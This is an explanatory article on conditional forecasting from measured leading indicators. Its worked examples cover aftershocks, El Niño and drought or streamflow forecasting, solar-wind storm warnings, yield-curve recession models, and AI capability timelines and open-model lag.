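# Conditional forecasting from observed leading indicators when the driver cannot be predicted

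## Forecasting from a measured state of the driver

Conditional forecasting from leading indicators is a way to forecast an event whose driver can be measured but not predicted. The forecaster first estimates the event's probability under each possible state of the driver, then measures the current state and uses the matching probability. Climate forecasters use this method with El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, and seismologists use it with the aftershocks of a large earthquake.

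Parents can't predict in October which week a child will bring a stomach bug home from school. But once a child wakes up ill on a Monday, they can estimate the chance that one of them will be ill by Thursday without forecasting the epidemic. Suppose that in past winters, one of the parents caught the bug within three days of a child falling ill about half the time, compared with one time in fifty when nobody in the house was ill. That is enough reason to call off a Thursday trip.

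The *driver* is the variable that influences the outcome and whose own future course is hard to predict. In this example, it is infection in the house. Its *state* is its measured value at a given time, here one child ill on Monday. The *outcome* is the event or quantity the forecaster wants to predict, here a parent ill by Thursday. The *link* is the estimated relation that gives the outcome's probability for each state of the driver, here one half with a sick child and one in fifty without. *Lead time* is the interval between the measurement and the outcome over which the measurement still improves the forecast. For the parents it is a few days, since knowing about Monday's illness barely helps predict whether they will be ill the week after next. A *leading indicator* is any measurement, such as the child's temperature, that changes before the outcome does and helps predict it.

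### What the measurement replaces

Write Y for the outcome and x for a state of the driver. Probability theory then gives

P(Y) = Σₓ P(Y | x) · P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the driver is in state x, P(Y | x) is the probability of the outcome given that state, and the sum runs over all the states the driver might be in. The left-hand side is an *unconditional forecast*, which averages over those states. Each P(Y | x) is a *conditional forecast*, and together the conditional forecasts make up the link.

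A forecaster who has not measured the driver needs both P(x), which nobody can predict, and the link P(Y | x). Measuring the driver sets P(x) to 1 for the observed state and 0 for every other, so the sum reduces to the single term P(Y | x) and the forecaster no longer needs to predict P(x). Even an exact measurement does not supply P(Y | x), which has to come from past cases or expert judgement.

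An invented example shows how much this can settle. Let the outcome have a probability of 40% when the driver is high and 10% when it is low, and let two forecasters agree on that. The first thinks the high state unlikely and gives it 10%, so her unconditional forecast is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. Her colleague gives the high state 60% and arrives at 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. They could argue about the driver for months. Then they measure it, find it high, and both say 40%. (Had they found it low, both would have said 10%.)

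A disagreement about the link, by contrast, grows when the driver is measured and found to be high. Suppose the colleague accepts the 10% chance of a high state but believes that the outcome then has a probability of only 15%. Before the measurement, the two forecasts are 13% and 10.5%, a difference that is easy to miss. After a high reading, they are 40% and 15%. Because the high state is rare, errors in the link can stay hidden until the driver is measured.

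Forecasters also use the identity when they cannot measure anything yet. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, describes an expert whose first guess for some event is 10%. The expert then estimates P(x), the probability of a related development, and how likely the event would be with and without it. Combining these three numbers using the identity gives 13%. This can make a person's beliefs more consistent and show where two people differ, but it still relies on a guess for P(x).

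### Three meanings of "conditional"

The parents' forecast is conditional on an observed present state, whereas economists usually condition on assumed future paths. Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints*, define conditional forecasts as projections of some variables given the future paths of others. They fitted a statistical model to 31 quarterly series on the US economy from 1976 to the end of 2019. They then imposed paths for inflation, unemployment and the ten-year Treasury rate over the next 13 quarters, taken from the baseline and severe scenarios of the Federal Reserve's 2020 stress test, and used the model to project the other variables. Under the severe scenario, projected output and housing starts fell sharply and reached their lowest point around the second half of 2021.

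A forecast from today's state already averages over whatever the driver may do before the outcome, while a forecast from an assumed path holds if that path comes true. Judging how likely the path is still requires the unpredictable P(x). For the pandemic recession of 2020, Chan and colleagues found that their model's first responses to the severe scenario mostly had the right direction and roughly the right size, except for the stock market, but the real economy fell much more abruptly and recovered much faster than the model forecast. They also cite earlier work in which forecasters who treated an uncertain path as fixed got ranges that were too narrow.

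The remaining meaning concerns intervention, or what happens to the outcome if someone sets the driver to a given value. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(x)) to distinguish it from P(Y | x), and the two can differ greatly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from American politics. A bad economy in 2027 is quite possibly more probable given a Democratic win in 2026, because a weak economy in 2026 would cost the Republican president's party votes and would also tend to last into 2027. But that higher probability would not show whether a Democratic win harms the economy.

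In an invented example, the economy has a 50% chance of already being weak in 2026. The Democrats win with probability 80% if it is weak and 40% if it is sound. Whoever wins, 2027 is bad with probability 60% if the economy was weak and 20% if it was sound. A bad 2027 then has a probability of 47% after a Democratic win and 30% after a Republican one, even though the winner has no effect on the economy. If someone could install either party by decree, the probability would be 40% in both cases. An investor who learns only that the Democrats have won is right to move to 47%, and an economist who assumes a Democratic win in advance and reasons from past correlations gets the same figure. A voter who wants to protect the economy, however, should ignore the 17-point difference.

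One remedy is to condition on the common cause as well. Among the cases with a weak economy, the probability is 60% whoever wins, so the spurious difference disappears. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasting systems could do this with many variables at once. It mentions at least one company that tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. This remedy can only correct for causes that someone thought to include.

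The decision determines which meaning a person needs. The parents who cancel a trip need only the observed state, but a government deciding whether to restrain the driver needs the answer to an intervention question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, recommends forecasts built around questions such as how AI capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic strategies. These are intervention questions, though they look like ordinary conditional forecasts, and an answer drawn from correlations alone could be as misleading as the 47%.

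### When the method works

Forecasting from a measured state of the driver requires that someone can measure the state in time, that the link between the driver and the outcome is stable, and that the outcome comes after the measurement.

Measurement has to be accurate as well as prompt. Suppose the two forecasters who gave the high state 10% and 60% have an instrument that is right 95% of the time whichever state holds. When it reads "high", the first should now think the high state 68% likely and forecast 30%, and the second should think it 97% likely and forecast 39%. Their forecasts are much closer than before, but they still differ because an imperfect reading leaves part of P(x) in the calculation. If the instrument is right only 80% of the time, the same reading leads to forecasts of 19% and 36%, which are no closer than they were before the measurement.

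The link must still hold for the current case. The parents' "half the time" comes from past winters, and a more contagious strain would make it wrong even if what they see on Monday morning looked the same. This error is harder to notice than a faulty thermometer, and detecting it requires a record of forecasts and outcomes.

The delay between measurement and outcome gives people time to act. A bug that struck the whole family within the same hour would leave no time for a warning. But if the delay is very long, the driver may move far from its measured state before the outcome occurs. A conditional forecast then averages over so many possible courses that it is little better than the base rate, the long-run frequency of the outcome regardless of the driver.

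### AI progress as a driver

AI capability is a candidate for this method. The harm someone could do with an AI system depends partly on what the system can do. Evaluators can test current systems, but forecasts of when future systems will reach a given capability differ by decades.

The newest of these forecasts give very short timelines. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group, the AI Futures Project, also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance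 of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". A month earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as human-level cognition, was two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

Other forecasters give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and their dates are conditional on that. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five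 times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher standard for performance, though not for cost, yet the group expects it decades sooner.

Some of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, published in September 2026, the 50% date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation (reported by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). In the previous round, described by Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the dates were 2047 and 2116. But Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, even among people with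 similar training in the same organizations.

Individual forecasts also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found their dates only "slightly shorter". By November the dates had jumped earlier again, chiefly because of a measurement of current progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability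 of a factor that high by November at under 4%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI predictions with events and found nearly all of them too slow, with company leaders the main exception. Todd himself forecast that AI systems would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

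Even if everyone has erred in the same direction, shifting every date forward would not make the driver predictable, because informed people disagree about the direction of the next error. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts treat the recent misses as one large correlated surprise and expect a return to the mean. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly than influential forecasts projected. Someone may well turn out to be right, but a decision-maker today cannot tell who, and so has no P(x) to rely on.

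That is a reason to measure the driver if the other conditions hold, but for AI each of them is in some doubt. Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones. Outsiders' measurements may therefore be out of date. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will come too late if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

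The relation between the driver and the outcome may also change over time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra ECI point must recently have increased AI's speed-up of software research by a larger factor than before. A forecaster who used the correct ECI but a relation fitted to older models would have underestimated the speed-up.

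The same group also conditioned directly, by keeping its existing model and retaining only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median date of February 2027 for the automated researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The two forecasters followed the same procedure, but used the 40% and 10% instead of a simulation. The February date deserves less confidence because the same model that supplied the link had given the reading such a low probability, and the group is still looking for what was wrong with the model.

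## Where the warning time comes from

The parents in the earlier example had a few days' warning because a virus takes time to pass from child to adult and make the adult ill. The delay has different causes in other systems. In an earthquake sequence, one shock triggers others over the following days and weeks. The tropical Pacific changes so slowly that its state in autumn still affects rainfall in winter. The solar wind, a stream of particles from the Sun, passes a measuring spacecraft before it reaches Earth.

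### Triggering: aftershocks

Nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the US Geological Survey does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future, according to its *PubTalk 1/2018* (2018). A prediction would have to give the time, place and magnitude. But seismologists can measure an earthquake within minutes after it happens, and that earthquake makes others nearby more likely because it changes the stress on its own fault and sometimes on neighbouring ones. Page, van der Elst and colleagues (2016) point out in *Three ingredients for Improved global aftershock forecasts* that the hazard after a large earthquake can be orders of magnitude above its long-term average.

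The largest earthquake in a cluster is the mainshock, and the smaller ones after it are aftershocks. Jones and Reasenberg (1996), in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*, compare aftershocks to the deaths in an actuary's tables, because the group follows a pattern even though each event is random. The daily number of aftershocks is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the mainshock, so the tenth day has about a tenth as many as the first. In California, aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more are about eight times as common as those of magnitude 6 or more.

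The Reasenberg–Jones formula combines these patterns:

R(t, M) = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) · (t + c)^(−p)

Here R is the expected number of aftershocks per day of magnitude M or larger, t is the time in days since the mainshock, and Mm is the mainshock's magnitude. The productivity a sets how many aftershocks a mainshock of a given size produces. The parameter b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises, and p sets how quickly they fall with time. The constant c, a small fraction of a day, describes the short period before the decay sets in. For a typical California sequence, Jones and Reasenberg give a = −1.67, b = 0.91, p = 1.08 and c = 0.05.

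Suppose a magnitude 7 earthquake has just struck, and a city wants to know the chance of a magnitude 6 or larger shock in the next seven days. The magnitude part of the formula is 10^(−1.67 + 0.91 × 1) = 10^(−0.76), or about 0.174. Adding up the time part over the week means integrating it from 0 to 7 days:

[0.05^(−0.08) − 7.05^(−0.08)] / 0.08 ≈ 5.19

The expected number of such shocks is therefore 0.174 × 5.19 ≈ 0.90. If they occur at random with that average, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.90), or about 59%.

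The city can repeat the calculation for later weeks. The probability is about 9% in the second week and below 3% in the week that starts a month after the mainshock. An engineer deciding when to send people back into a cracked building can use those numbers, although nobody can predict the day of a shock.

The 59% depends heavily on the productivity, and Page and colleagues found that average productivity differs by almost a factor of ten between the world's tectonic regions. With a tenth of the California productivity, the same magnitude 7 earthquake, measured equally well, would give a probability of about 9% in the first week.

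The choice of parameters made a large difference to the forecast after a magnitude 7 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in northern California in December 2024. The generic parameters would have put the chance of a magnitude 5 aftershock within a week at over 99%, but the official forecast was 34% (The Watchers, 2024). Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues had already refitted the model to sequences since 1980 in *Updated California aftershock parameters* (2018). They found that earthquakes in the Mendocino area produce far fewer aftershocks than those in the rest of the state. They also found fewer aftershocks on average across California than the original analysis had, probably because it left out sequences with few aftershocks. A day after the earthquake, a seismologist on KMUD local radio's *Friday Afternoon Update* put the chance of a magnitude 5 at about 33% and of a magnitude 6 at 4%. She had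 thought that a magnitude 5 had already happened, until a revision lowered its magnitude.

USGS starts with a range of productivity values from past sequences in the same kind of region, works out the distribution of aftershock numbers for each value, and averages those distributions, weighted by the probability of each value. This is the identity from the previous section, with productivity as the unknown state. As aftershocks arrive, the agency uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the values that fit them. According to Jones and Reasenberg, one or two days of data are usually enough to estimate a sequence's own parameters reliably, so the warning improves while the most dangerous period of the sequence is passing.

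USGS published its first forecast within 35 minutes of a magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, according to *Aftershock forecasts following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California, earthquakes*. The agency updated the forecast over the next day and a half, and then a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck. The formula allows for a later earthquake larger than the mainshock, but with the generic California parameters it gives only about a 2.5% chance of one that large in the week after a 6.4. One such event isn't enough to tell whether the 2.5% was wrong. However, the formula treats every aftershock as a product of the mainshock, so USGS warns that it may do badly when large aftershocks set off many of their own, or in swarms of similar-sized earthquakes.

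### Persistence and slow response: El Niño

El Niño gives months of warning because the ocean stores heat and loses it slowly. In a normal year, the warmest water and heaviest rain in the tropical Pacific are in the west. During El Niño, the central and eastern Pacific warm up and the rain moves east, which shifts the winds that steer winter storms thousands of kilometres away. La Niña is the opposite, cooler state. Forecasters usually track both by the surface temperature in a central region called Niño-3.4. By the usual definition, a three-month average at least 0.5°C above normal indicates El Niño, and one at least 0.5°C below normal indicates La Niña.

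El Niño is clearly under way at the end of 2026. On 12 November, the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), the official US outlook, put Niño-3.4 at 2.5°C above normal and the chance of a strong or very strong El Niño lasting through January–March at over 79%. ENSO, short for El Niño–Southern Oscillation, is the whole cycle that El Niño is part of. The Center's status report of 30 November, *ENSO* (2026), gave the latest weekly reading as 2.4°C above normal.

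MundoNow's *El Niño Could Reach Historic Intensity* (2026) reported that the official outlook favours a wetter winter than usual across the southern United States, from California to Florida. But the Climate Prediction Center stresses that even a very strong El Niño only makes its typical effects more likely, so a forecaster who knew exactly how El Niño would develop could still give only a probability distribution for rain.

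The same measurement is much less useful for forecasting in spring. Forecasts of El Niño made between June and December are generally better than those made between February and May. NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* (2026) calls this difference the spring predictability barrier. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which includes the Climate Prediction Center.) El Niño and La Niña tend to develop between April and June and to peak around December. In March, last winter's event is usually fading and the next has barely begun, so a few weeks of unusual wind can still push the ocean toward either El Niño or La Niña. By September an event is normally established and tends to last through the winter.

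The forecasts for 2026 followed this pattern. On 9 April the Climate Prediction Center found the Pacific neutral and gave El Niño a 61% chance of emerging in May–July. A month later it raised that to 82% and gave a 96% chance of El Niño the following winter. The water below the surface had been warming since mid-December 2025, about four months before the surface of the east-central Pacific began to warm steadily. Heat below the surface is thus a leading indicator of the driver itself, though it was not enough to make anyone certain in April.

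Even in autumn, an event's strength is harder to forecast than its presence. In October, the forecast chance of a record El Niño in October–December was 83%. By November it had dropped to about 60%, although Niño-3.4 had risen from 2.1°C to 2.5°C above normal.

In *Improving seasonal predictions of meteorological drought by conditioning on ENSO states*, Pieper, Düsterhus and Baehr (2021) tested how much the state of the Pacific adds to forecasts of winter drought. Earlier studies had found useful forecasts of their drought measure, which covers three months of rain, only one month ahead. The team started a climate model of the ocean and atmosphere from conditions at the beginning of each November from 1982 to 2013, and ran it ten times for each year with slight variations. They compared the simulated rain for December to February, months two to four of the forecast, with observations. They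 counted a winter as a drought if rainfall was at least one standard deviation below normal, which by definition happens about 16% of the time.

Across all years, the model's drought forecasts had little skill almost anywhere. *Skill* is the improvement in a forecast's score over a reference, here the 16% base rate. The researchers then scored only the years in which El Niño or La Niña was already present in August–October. They accepted a location only if the forecasts had significant skill in those years and observed rain there also correlated with the state of the Pacific, so that a physical connection could explain the result. Large areas met both criteria in the southern United States and northern Mexico during La Niña, and in northern South America during El Niño, which are the conditions that tend to make each region dry.

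Pieper and colleagues identified the years in which the climate model's forecasts can be trusted, without improving the model itself. A forecaster who judged the model by its average performance over all winters would have discarded good forecasts along with the bad. Checking conditions in the Pacific first shows when a drought warning four months ahead deserves attention. In the present El Niño, such warnings deserve attention for northern South America.

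When the researchers selected years by the state in the previous June–August, the area with reliable forecasts grew by 44% in the North American region and 46% in the South American one. Events that exist by summer usually strengthen by December and affect rainfall over a wider area.

The climate model also did better than a simple statistical forecast based only on the summer Pacific temperature. On a scale where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect, the climate model scored 0.64 for droughts in the North American region and 0.68 in the South American one, while the statistical forecast scored 0.54 and 0.31. The comparison favored the statistical forecast, because the team fitted it to the same years on which it was scored.

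Elsewhere in the world, conditioning helped only in scattered single locations, even where El Niño is known to affect rain. Pieper and colleagues think their model represents those distant effects too poorly. Conditioning also offers nothing in neutral years. The evidence is limited because selecting by state left as few as five or six independent winters, and running ten simulations of each winter doesn't add independent ones. The scores come from places that had already passed the test, and June–August was chosen using the same winters, so both probably look better than they would on new data. The physical connection makes it unlikely that the result is due to chance, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

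### Travel delay: the solar wind

The solar wind carries a magnetic field from the Sun. When that field points south as it reaches Earth, it connects with Earth's field and lets energy into the space around the planet. A strong southward field that lasts for hours can cause a geomagnetic storm, which drives unwanted currents through power lines and disturbs radio and satellite navigation. Telescopes can show a large eruption leaving the Sun a day or more before it reaches Earth, but forecasters can't reliably tell from the images which way its magnetic field will point when it arrives.

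Forecasters measure the magnetic field on its way to Earth. Spacecraft such as NASA's ACE and NOAA's DSCOVR have done this from about 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth, a hundredth of the distance to the Sun. Their radio signals reach the ground in five seconds. The solar wind takes about an hour at an ordinary speed of 400 kilometres per second, half an hour at 800, and just over 12 minutes at the 2,000 that an exceptional eruption might reach, so the most violent eruptions leave the least warning time.

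An hour's warning gives a grid operator enough time to call off maintenance, put lines back into service, bring up reserve generators and send less power over vulnerable long-distance lines, but not to replace a transformer. Satellite operators can postpone manoeuvres, and surveyors who depend on precise satellite positioning can delay their work. If the warning is half an hour or less, people need to have agreed beforehand which step to take at each reading.

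The spacecraft also measures the wind's speed, so forecasters know roughly when each reading will apply at Earth. It can't measure wind that hasn't reached it yet, so if the field turns south three hours into a storm, operators learn of the change only an hour or less before it reaches Earth.

### Past the lead time

Once the lead time has run out, the forecast drifts back towards the base rate. Take the two forecasters' link again, 40% when the driver is high and 10% when it is low, and suppose the driver is high a fifth of the time in the long run. The base rate is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Suppose also that a high reading loses a fifth of its remaining information every month. After h months the forecast is

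16% + 24% × 0.8^h

It starts at 40% and falls to 28% after three months, 22% after six months, and 18% after a year. A forecaster who still said 40% for next year would be treating an old reading as current.

Aftershocks fade more slowly than this. Jones and Reasenberg calculated that after a magnitude 7 earthquake in California, the chance of a magnitude 5 or larger aftershock in a 30-day period is 85% if the period starts a week after the mainshock, 33% if it starts after 60 days, and still 7% if it starts after a year. Seismologists stop speaking of aftershocks when the local rate of earthquakes returns to what it was before the mainshock, which happens sooner in a region that normally has many earthquakes.

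El Niño conditions in one winter can mean a below-average chance of El Niño the following summer. On 1 December, the World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) gave El Niño a near-100% chance of lasting through January–March, 90% for February–April and 80% for March–May. NOAA's figure for April–June was 38%, according to MundoNow. For June–August, NOAA gave neutral conditions 61% and La Niña 33%, which leaves about 6% for El Niño. In the 31 years to 2013, Pieper and colleagues counted five summers with La Niña and six with El Niño, or 16% and 19%. The forecast for next summer is therefore close to the base rate for neutral conditions, but La Niña is twice as likely as usual and El Niño a third as likely. The current El Niño still helps to forecast next summer, but it makes El Niño less likely then, whereas persistence alone would make it more likely.

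To look further ahead, forecasters have to predict the driver itself, as the Climate Prediction Center does with its models of the Pacific. The forecast then depends on P(x) again. For El Niño, such forecasts are often useful because scientists have records of many past cycles and understand the physics well, but in April 2026 P(x) was still only 61%.

### Delays between AI capability and misuse

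Travel delay is the most promising source of lead time for AI. New capabilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, which a few companies run on their own servers. Later, some developers release models of similar ability with open weights, so anyone can download them, run them without supervision and remove their safeguards. An evaluator who tests the most advanced models today may therefore be measuring capabilities that will be available to everyone after the delay.

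Epoch AI estimated that delay in 2024, finding that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using the ECI, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the lower figure doesn't by itself prove that the gap has narrowed, and neither estimate covers 2026 models. If the lag is three months and an evaluator needs six weeks to test a model and publish the result, about half the warning time is left. That may be enough time to patch known software flaws, but probably not to pass a law.

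The comparison with the solar wind is imperfect in several ways. A spacecraft can measure the wind's speed, but nobody can tell from a new closed model how soon an open one will match it. Some open models arrive sooner than the average lag, and those are the dangerous cases. The ECI measures general ability, so a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may spread faster or more slowly. Someone who gets around a closed model's safeguards can also misuse it on the day of its release, without waiting for an open model. The only warning then is the time between the company's internal tests and the release, and evaluators get that warning only if the company gives them early access.

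The time offenders take to start using a new model could add to the lead time. They must notice that the model is useful, learn to work with it and often obtain other things, such as money, materials or access to a network. This might take many months for a biological attack but only days for online fraud. Without records of when offenders first had access to a capability and when they first used it, any figure for this delay is a guess.

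AI capability persists more reliably than El Niño in one respect, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It has also kept rising, whereas El Niño conditions eventually reverse. The measured capability of the best open model is therefore a minimum for next year, and a forecast that assumes no change will probably be too low.

A successful attack using a new AI-assisted method could trigger more attacks if other criminals hear of it. The first attack would then serve as a warning of the rest, though its own victims would get no warning. To quantify this, forecasters would need a catalogue of many past sequences of attacks, with the time and size of each attack, like the one seismologists had for earthquakes in California. They would also have to account for defenders, who can respond to the first attack in ways that a fault can't respond to an earthquake.

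An AI forecast that looks further ahead than these delays has no stable base rate to rely on. The frequency of AI-assisted attacks when no model could help much is a poor guide to their frequency when many models can. Forecasting that far ahead therefore requires predicting capability itself.

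## Estimating conditional distributions from past cases

The parents found their link by counting cases from past winters. Counting is enough when the driver has two states and there are plenty of cases. But Pacific temperature varies continuously, so no earlier year matches this one exactly, and forecasters have to decide how much weight to give similar years.

Hydrologists often use only the past years most similar to the current one. Economists usually fit a curve to the whole record, which uses more cases but assumes that the curve has the right shape.

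### Analogues: rivers and El Niño

Dam operators on the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, want to know in winter how much meltwater will arrive in May and June. Several US agencies forecast this with *ensemble streamflow prediction*. A hydrologist starts a computer model of the river basin from its present snow and soil moisture, then runs it once with each past year's weather. Fifty years of weather give fifty possible flows. If ten are too low to fill a reservoir, the forecast probability of a shortfall is 20%.

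The standard version treats every past year as equally likely to repeat. But El Niño winters in this region tend to be warm and dry, and La Niña winters cold and wet. An analogue forecast therefore keeps only the years in which the driver was in a similar state, or gives those years more weight.

Hamlet and Lettenmaier (1999), in *Columbia River Streamflow Forecasting Based on ENSO and PDO Climate Signals*, sorted past years into six categories by combining El Niño, neutral and La Niña conditions with the two phases of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slower pattern in the North Pacific whose phases last about 25 years. To forecast each coming year, they ran their river model only with weather from past years in the matching category. This gave useful forecasts about six months earlier than existing practice, with narrower ranges than forecasts based on the full record.

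The narrower ranges came from very few cases. The weather data covered 41 years, and some of the six categories contained only three years. If the coming year is a random draw from its category, the chance that its flow falls outside the range of n past years is 2/(n + 1). That is about 5% for all 41 years, 15% for the 12 years used in the forecast for 1999, and 50% for three years.

Hamlet and Lettenmaier tested the method on the ten years from 1989 to 1998, and seven of those forecasts used only three past years. Even so, 95% of the monthly flows from April to September fell inside the forecast range. A range based on three years would normally miss more often, so luck probably helped. The test also assumed that the forecaster already knew how El Niño would develop. In the other six months, the range from the full record contained more of the flows than the method's range did. The largest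 miss came in 1997, an exceptionally wet year that was forecast from three past years.

Beckers, Weerts and colleagues (2016), in *ENSO-conditioned weather resampling method for seasonal ensemble streamflow prediction*, found a way to keep the sharper forecast without losing so many cases. They measured the state of the Pacific with an index that combines several readings of the ocean and atmosphere. Write m for the index today and m_y for its value on the same date in past year y. Their method draws year y with probability

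P(y) = (1/N) · exp[−w (m_y − m)²]

where N makes the probabilities add up to one and w sets how strict the match has to be. The team used w = 25. A year whose index differs from today's by 0.1 then gets 78% of the weight of a perfect match. At a difference of 0.2 it gets 37%, and at 0.5 only 0.2%. With w = 10, that last year would still get 8%.

The team kept the ten most similar years whole and built 40 synthetic years to bring the total back to 50. For each synthetic year, they used the formula to draw a past year and took one month of its weather. They then compared the index at the start of that year's next month with its values in the other years, drew again, and continued month by month. A synthetic year can therefore join a dry January from one decade to a dry February from another.

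Beckers and colleagues tested this on 50 years of past flows, leaving out the weather of the year they were forecasting. More than two months ahead, forecasts of May and June flows at two dams were 5–10% better than forecasts that weighted all years equally. At a third dam, Libby, where El Niño has the least influence, they found no improvement. Without synthetic years, forecasts at all three dams became worse than those from the full record once fewer than ten selected years remained.

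Synthetic years can't make up for a shortage of similar past years. In December 1997, during an extreme El Niño, so few past years had a similar index that the 50 synthetic forecasts included only 17 distinct ones after five months. All 50 were distinct when the forecasts started from the average conditions of December 1978. The state of the Pacific matters most during a very strong El Niño, which forecasters again face at the end of 2026, but they have few similar years to draw on.

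The 5–10% gain may also be an overestimate, because the team chose both the index and the number of years by how well they worked on the same record used to calculate the scores. However, three other studies chose 7, 9 and 12 years, so the choice of ten seems less likely to be a coincidence. One earlier study reported a gain of 28% at one site but only 4% and 6% at two others, so a forecaster can't assume that the gain on one river will apply to another.

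In *Seasonal streamflow forecasting by conditioning climatology with precipitation indices*, Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues (2017) forecast streamflow in 16 French river basins using past years selected by their similarity to a seasonal rainfall forecast. This generally made the forecast ranges narrower but sometimes made them less reliable, meaning that outcomes matched the stated probabilities less well. A farmer who plants according to a range that is too narrow may do worse than one who uses the wider range from all past years.

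Analogues also contain no weather more extreme than what has already been recorded. The river model partly compensates by combining past weather with present conditions. In May 1999, after a winter of record snow, one of Hamlet and Lettenmaier's runs for the following year produced a higher flow than any in their data.

### Probit regression: recessions and the yield curve

When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, a forecaster can use every past case by assuming that the event's probability changes smoothly with the driver. *Probit regression* is a standard way to do this, and its best-known application is forecasting US recessions from interest rates.

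The *yield spread* is the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. It is usually positive. When investors expect a recession, they expect the central bank to cut short-term rates, so they accept a lower rate on long bonds today. The spread can then turn negative, which economists call an inverted yield curve.

Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin published the model in 1996, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*:

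P(recession four quarters from now) = Φ(α + β × spread)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0 into 50% and −1.645 into 5%. We can think of the formula as describing a hidden index of economic weakness, equal to α + β × spread plus a normally distributed random term. A recession occurs whenever the index is above zero.

For each quarter from 1960 to early 1995, Estrella and Mishkin recorded the spread and whether the economy was in recession four quarters later. They took the recession dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body whose dating economists generally accept. They then chose the α and β that made this history most probable. For any α and β, the probability of the history is the product of P for every quarter with a recession four quarters later and 1 − P for every other quarter.

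Values of about −0.66 for α and −0.81 for β reproduce the published probabilities. The chance of recession is then 7% when the spread is +1 percentage point, 25% when it is zero, 56% when it is −1 and 83% when it is −2. In early 1981 the spread was −2.18, which gives an 87% chance, and the economy was in recession a year later.

The spread turned negative again in late October 2022 and stayed negative until December 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes an updated version of the model every month. In May 2023, when the spread was about −1.7, that version gave a probability of about 71% for a recession in May 2024, the highest figure since the early 1980s. The 1996 coefficients would have given 76%.

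No recession came. The economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024 and was still growing in 2025. The period covered by the last warnings from the long inversion ended in December 2025, so a downturn after the oil shock of 2026 would come too late to make them correct.

A forecast of 71% should fail 29% of the time, so one failure counts against the model but doesn't refute it. The United States has been in recession for about one month in eight since 1960. A forecaster who always used that base rate would have given an 88% chance of no recession, about three times the model's 29%. The model's many monthly warnings count as one failure because they all came from the same inversion.

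The spread turned negative before all eight recessions from 1969 to 2020. Economists fitted the model to data that included most of them. The 2020 case is a doubtful success because bond investors in 2019 could hardly have foreseen a pandemic.

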